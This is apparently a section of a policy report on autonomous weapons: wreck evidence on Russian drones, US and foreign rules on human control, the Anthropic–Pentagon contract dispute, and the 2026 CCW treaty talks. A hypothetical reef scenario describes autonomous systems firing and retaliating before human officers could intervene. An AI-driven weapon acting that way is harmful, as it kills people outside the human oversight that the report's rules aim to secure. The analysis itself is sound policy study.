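Investigators in Ukraine have been able to examine wrecks, which are mostly missing from the public evidence on Libya. The most important case is the V2U, a Russian attack drone. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined V2U drones found a computer powerful enough to recognise targets but none of the parts an operator would need to control the drone. CSIS also cites the drones' flights through jamming, their independent selection of targets, and visual markings that appear to help them coordinate in groups.

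Other V2U drones did have a radio link. The Ukrainian technology site Mezha reports that Ukraine's military intelligence agency found a modem that used a Ukrainian mobile SIM card and would have let a pilot fly the drone by video. The agency also said the drone could search for and select targets by itself. When a drone can do both, investigators can't tell from the wreck whether a pilot was flying it or it was selecting targets by itself.

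The two accounts may describe different versions of the V2U. Mezha also reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, has pointed out where earlier models carried their modem. The designers may have removed it later. If so, investigators could infer little from one V2U without a modem about another that struck a town months earlier, and they would have to examine wrecks from each version.

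Beskrestnov also examined the wreck of a Molniya, a cheaper Russian drone that had hit a Ukrainian facility. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* reports that it contained a camera and a computer but no visible control antenna. Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's defence minister, took this as a sign that navigation, target selection and attack would all become autonomous. He may be right, but a person could have chosen this target before launch, since a facility does not move. No independent laboratory has publicly confirmed which chip the drone used.

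Video of an attack can be just as ambiguous. The maker of Russia's Lancet drone credits it with hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones, and one Lancet operator has described a feature that takes over in the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who watched footage of such a strike told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a person's steering. A person had probably chosen the target either way, so the disagreement is about how the Lancet was steered.

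The Institute for the Study of War's earlier assessment, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, said that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify the target and some communication during the flight. The V2U without a modem is stronger evidence of autonomy than anything published about the Kargu-2, because the evidence includes both missing hardware and observed behaviour. But most of it comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists, whose country is at war with Russia. Independent investigators would want to examine the drones and, if possible, run the recovered software on test images.

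### Whether any state has tested the scheme

No state appears to have tested Gubrud and Altmann's scheme. In April 2024, eleven years after the paper, Altmann still described it as a general concept that needed development, testing and a systematic study of how states might cheat. Computer scientists could begin with simulations, but tests on real weapons would need governments to cooperate. Altmann points to joint work on checking nuclear disarmament, such as the UK–Norway Initiative, in which the two countries practised inspecting the dismantling of a mock warhead.

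Altmann sees political will as the main problem. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, because armed forces already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks, hash functions are free, and Altmann expects the extra equipment to cost very little compared with the weapons. States could start without a treaty by giving their codes to an intermediary that both sides trust.

A useful trial would include deliberate cheating. One team could fly 1,000 practice attacks under jamming, let software choose the target in 50 of them, and fake the records of those 50. A second team would then try to identify the 50. This would measure how often inspectors recognise a false record and how often they accuse an honest operator. Nobody has published an estimate of either rate.

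## National rules and international agreements on human control

Armed forces already work under some limits on autonomous weapons, although no foreign inspector checks compliance. Some limits are a government's own regulations, which it can waive. Others are terms in a supplier's contract or joint statements by governments. How well armed forces comply with each limit depends on who can punish a breach.

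### The American review and its exceptions

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires senior Pentagon officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development starts, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the project, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon enters service, it needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and again from the vice chairman.

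These officials check that the design lets commanders exercise appropriate judgment and that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for instructions. By the second review, the developers must have tested the weapon realistically and written the training and procedures for its crews, and lawyers must have reviewed it.

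The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, so the drone that lost its link after an operator chose a tank would not need a review. Supervised weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, as long as they fire at objects and not at people. A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Jammers and other weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment are exempt too.

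Navy A's boat at the reef nearly fits the exemption for uncrewed vessels, since it fired at another uncrewed boat to protect itself. But the exemption requires an operator who can step in, and the first alert reached a duty officer 17 seconds after the shot. An American navy lawyer could reasonably argue that the exemption applies or that it doesn't. B's missile battery would be a clearer case for review, because it was retaliating and nothing was about to hit it.

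The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can also waive it, because the directive is not a statute. In practice, the review lasts only as long as the Pentagon's leaders want it. Laws passed in 2023 and 2024 make it harder to drop quietly, because they require the Pentagon to tell Congress when it changes the directive and to report regularly until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

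The Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The office does not approve weapons under the directive, so the vacancies did not stop those reviews. But they suggest that the Pentagon gave oversight low priority while it was asking for a fourfold increase in spending on autonomous systems.

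### What a Senate committee wanted to put into law

In June 2026, the US Senate Armed Services Committee wrote rules for autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the annual defence policy bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the rules largely followed a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted them. The committee also endorsed the Pentagon's plans for lethal autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology.

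The draft would turn the directive's review into law and keep its standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment". It goes further by listing what that standard requires of a system. People must be able to supervise it, intervene, shut it down and take manual control if it fails. The system must give them enough data to monitor it, and must keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place.

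The requirement to keep records may be the most useful of these. For the Minab school, records could show what Maven displayed and where its information came from. But they would stay inside the American government unless somebody published them. The draft also sets no minimum time for a review, so an officer could approve a target in 20 seconds and still count as supervising the system.

The draft bans using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

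Putting the review into law would put it beyond the Barrier Removal Board's authority. The committee's approval did not make it law, because the House and the Senate still have to pass the same text, and the two chambers often drop provisions when they merge their versions of the defence bill. Enforcement would also depend on funding, because the draft gives much of the checking to the Pentagon's operational testing office. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

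### Anthropic's contract and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also limit how the military uses their AI, and in February 2026 the Pentagon responded to limits set by Anthropic. Anthropic's language model, Claude, was already running on classified networks under terms that barred the military from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or to run fully autonomous weapons. In the January strategy, Hegseth had told officials to put "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts within 180 days, which ruled out both restrictions.

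Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the day before the deadline. He objected that current models were "simply not reliable enough" to run autonomous weapons without human oversight. He did not object to such weapons in principle, and wrote that they might one day prove critical to national defence.

The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. Its complaint was about who decides how the military uses AI. A military has a real problem if it must ask a supplier's permission in the middle of an operation, particularly if the contract is vague about which uses it forbids. Elected governments also have a better claim than a company to decide how a country fights. But a supplier that knows its product is unreliable for some purpose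 is ordinarily expected to warn the customer, and may refuse to sell it for that purpose.

Shortly before the deadline on 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. After the deadline passed, Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Congress wrote the powers for such designations mainly to keep out suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. The designation bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The war with Iran began the day after Hegseth's announcement, and American forces kept using Claude in Maven.

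Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 26 March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked Trump's order and one of the designations. She found that the government was probably punishing the company for criticising it in public, and called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Its judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of a court managing military procurement during a war. Both orders were interim, and neither depended on whether a language model is reliable enough to control a weapon.

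Other companies accepted looser terms. Elon Musk's xAI agreed to all lawful uses. OpenAI, which announced its agreement on the evening of Anthropic's deadline, accepted the same phrase but added that its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This clause is weaker than Anthropic's limit, though it sounds similar, because Pentagon policy does not require a person to approve each attack. The clause therefore forbids little that the Pentagon's directive allows, and it could forbid less if the Pentagon revised the directive. OpenAI's requirement that its models run only in the cloud is probably the stronger restriction, at least for small drones that have to work without a connection. The news site The Information reported in April that Google had also accepted any lawful government purpose, under an agreement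 that included wording against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight but gave Google no right to veto the military's decisions.

A contract limit is therefore weak when the customer can find another supplier within hours. Anthropic's limit was also narrower than many people in the public debate implied. It did not stop Claude from helping to rank targets in Iran, because people approved the strikes.

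### Chinese and British rules

China's stated position sounds stricter than the American one. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, Chinese diplomats divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should ban, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. They gave unacceptable weapons five characteristics:

- The weapon is lethal.
- No person intervenes at any point while it carries out its task.
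- Nobody can stop it after activation.
- It kills and injures indiscriminately.
- It can learn and expand its own abilities beyond what people expect.

The wording suggests that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. Few armies would want such a weapon, because they could not call it off even if it attacked their own troops. A drone that hunts for tanks by itself but accepts an order to return would be acceptable under this test, although it is an autonomous weapon under both the American and the ICRC's definitions. China could therefore support a ban on these terms and still build almost any weapon it is likely to want. It has not published a detailed counterpart to Directive 3000.09, so outsiders can't tell which officials must approve a new Chinese weapon or what tests it has to pass.

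Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, sets out how the Ministry of Defence should manage AI in general. It makes a named senior officer in each part of the ministry responsible for the ethical use of AI. Besides weapons, it covers software that advises people, which the American directive does not cover. But "context-appropriate" is as open to interpretation as the American "appropriate", and the ministry itself enforces JSP 936.

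### Five days in Geneva

The best chance for a binding international rule came in November 2026, at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW has 128 member states and regulates particular weapons by adding protocols. It has five so far, including one on blinding lasers, and the latest dates from 2003. In October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a sixth. They wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol before the end of 2027, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, a group that supports a treaty.

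Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the question, then proposed a slower version. His draft gave negotiators 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The goal was still a protocol, which would bind the states that accepted it.

The negotiators would have had a draft to work from. In 2023, CCW members had told a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group worked on the text from 2024 and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. But NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that American and Russian representatives had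 by then removed several safeguards from the draft, including provisions on ethics and oversight.

Counts of the treaty's supporters vary because they measure different things. On 29 October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee voted for moving to negotiations on "an instrument", which need not be binding. Five voted against (the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel), and nine abstained. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. The CCW has only 128 members, so some of those countries must be outside it. During the conference, the campaign recorded 98 states "supporting or open to" a binding instrument, according to the legal news site Jurist.

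The CCW decides by consensus, so none of these majorities was enough to adopt the proposal. Russia began by blocking the agenda on Monday. The table shows the wording over the rest of the week, as Løvold describes it in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

| Time | Wording under discussion | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 | |
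| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Both the task and the result were in doubt |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" | New rules became optional |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | The result no longer had to be binding |
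| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone |

The meetings were closed, so this account relies on what delegates told a supporter of the treaty. Russia reportedly objected to the last words to be removed, and its delegation said it had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. The final decision gives the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only at the end whether the text becomes a binding protocol.

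Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the talks, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the compromise a "significant step forward". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also saw it as an achievement but acknowledged that it might fall short. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

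The Swiss view has some merit. The old mandate covered only "elements" of an instrument, while the new one covers the instrument itself and sets a date. The verb matters less than one might think from the late-night argument over it. In 2019, Russia sponsored a UN resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the General Assembly adopted that convention five years later. But that resolution named a convention as the goal, and the committee could vote if it could not reach consensus. The CCW group's mandate does not name a convention and the group cannot vote, so Russia or the United States can block the text, its legal form, or both.

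### The objectors' case

The United States and Russia argue that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every attack, so a commander who launches a drone into a crowded market breaks the law even if no treaty mentions drones. The United States did propose a five-year mandate for talks on a non-binding agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). Britain, Germany and France wanted negotiations that left the legal form open, which is fairly close to what the conference adopted.

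Russia has also argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. According to a United Nations transcript of the expert group's talks, Turkey's representative said that references to control and human judgment did not create new legal standards and should not be read as requiring constant, direct control of a weapon at every phase. Under Turkey's reading, states could still use guns that defend ships against missiles, which a badly drafted rule could ban by accident.

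Supporters of a treaty reply that the existing rules assume somebody is judging each attack, but that users of these weapons probably won't know what they will hit, a point the ICRC stresses in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people can't adequately understand, predict or control.

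The objectors are right that the law already applies, but that doesn't determine how long a drone may search by itself or over how large an area. States disagree about whether the law implies human control at all, and a treaty could settle this for its members. If the law did require everything the treaty's supporters want, the objectors would lose little by writing it down. Their resistance to the words "prohibitions and restrictions" suggests they expect a treaty to forbid things they now consider lawful.

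Cheating is hard to detect, which gives them another reason, but this is a stronger argument against a complete ban than against limits on size, range or flight time.

### Declarations without the great powers, and between them

Some governments have tried voluntary principles instead. In February 2026, Spain hosted the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña. Its declaration affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and calls for clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. It also encourages governments to share information about their national oversight where security allows. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed it. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not.

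About 60 countries endorsed the document at each of the two earlier summits. The United States endorsed both, and China endorsed the first. Like those documents, the A Coruña text was not binding, so fear of a legal obligation can't fully explain the drop in endorsements. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were in a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves when their adversaries might not.

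The United States and China have made their own statements on human control:

| Date | Statement | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' written accounts of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi |
| September 2026 | The two countries will hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI incidents | An American announcement after a summit |
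| November 2026 | AI should be "always under human control" | China's account of a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi |
| November 2026 | People must always be involved in military decisions made with AI | Remarks by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |

The 2024 statement is narrow, but both governments published it, so either can cite it to the other. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the early-warning software that would inform that decision, so a president with four minutes to respond to a false alarm would still be in control under the statement.

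Bessent's version is far broader and, taken literally, would rule out any weapon that selects targets without a person, including many that both countries are developing. But according to Voice of America (2026), it appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Trump said the two leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). China's phrase concerns AI in general and does not explain what control means. About ten days of diplomacy in the same month also produced no American support for a binding rule in Geneva. The safest conclusion is that the two governments have agreed in writing only about nuclear launch decisions, and that their statements about everything else are compatible but vague.

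### What each route could achieve

If the CCW talks stall, supporters of a treaty have other options. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points to Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the members, 65 of 128, can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol, open to all states. By August 2026, 66 members had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. That is one more than needed, and a state that likes the text may not want to override the United States and Russia to pursue it.

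States could also negotiate a separate treaty while staying in the CCW, as many did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, warned in March 2026 that a treaty might emerge outside the CCW. The mine ban attracted more than 160 members without the United States, Russia or China, and it made mines harder to justify even for some countries that stayed out. But such a treaty can also weaken, as the mine ban did when several European members recently withdrew because they fear Russia.

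Governments could also agree on less demanding confidence-building measures, such as warning each other about exercises with uncrewed forces, comparing testing methods or deciding whom to call after an accident. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972 and kept it through later crises, partly because it limited behaviour that their own captains found dangerous.

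| | CCW instrument | Treaty outside the CCW | Confidence-building measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would probably join | Potentially all the main military powers, if the text is weak enough | Many of the 130 supporters, but probably not the United States, Russia or Israel | Pairs of rivals, including the United States and China |
| What others could check | Little, unless states add inspections or sealed records, since the CCW has no inspectors | Whatever the members agree to, but only in their own forces | Whether the other side gives notice and answers calls |
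| What it leaves out | Possibly any binding rule, and probably decision-support systems | The forces that build the most advanced weapons | Any limit on the weapons themselves |

An incident channel would not have saved the crew of B's battery at the reef, because the missile hit them before the duty officers could reach even their own commanders. The channel could still have helped in the following hour, when each government had reason, from its records, to think the other had fired first. A treaty requiring human approval for automatic retaliation would have prevented the deaths if both sides had joined and obeyed it.

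These routes are compatible. Willing states could sign a treaty and test sealed records on their own drones, and the results might make a later agreement with the great powers easier. But a separate treaty could also give the objectors an excuse to stop negotiating in Geneva.

### The missing rule on decision support

All the main treaty proposals are about weapons that act without a person. The *Rolling text* (December 2025), a draft from the GGE on LAWS expert group, describes an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. An army could avoid the rule by adding a person who clicks "approve", though not simply by putting the targeting program on a separate computer, because the combination can include software.

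By that test, the reported use of Lavender in Gaza falls outside the definition because an officer looked at each name for about 20 seconds. The strike on the Minab school also falls outside it because people approved the strike. These are among the best-documented cases of people failing to catch a wrong target, or having little chance to, and a treaty with this definition would have changed neither. It could even encourage armies to switch from autonomous weapons to hurried human approval, which is legal and almost as fast.

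The draft's standard of "context appropriate human judgment and control" could be useful here. But as Al-Monitor describes it, the standard is meant to ensure that autonomous systems comply with humanitarian law, and it doesn't apply to an officer reading recommendations on a screen.

Humanitarian law does apply to that officer, including the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. Some of the weaker instruments also apply, because the REAIM declaration and the British directive cover military AI in general, and the Senate committee's draft covers both military AI and autonomous weapons. None of them sets a minimum for what a reviewer must see or a maximum number of targets per reviewer.

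The gap has practical causes. Almost every headquarters uses software to sort information, and a rule broad enough to cover Maven might also cover a spreadsheet. Limiting the scope also made it easier for the expert group to agree. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warned that states might be missing a chance to connect the talks on autonomous weapons with the wider discussions on military AI. The expert group could take up the subject in 2027, but only by consensus, so the United States, which relies on Maven, could block it.
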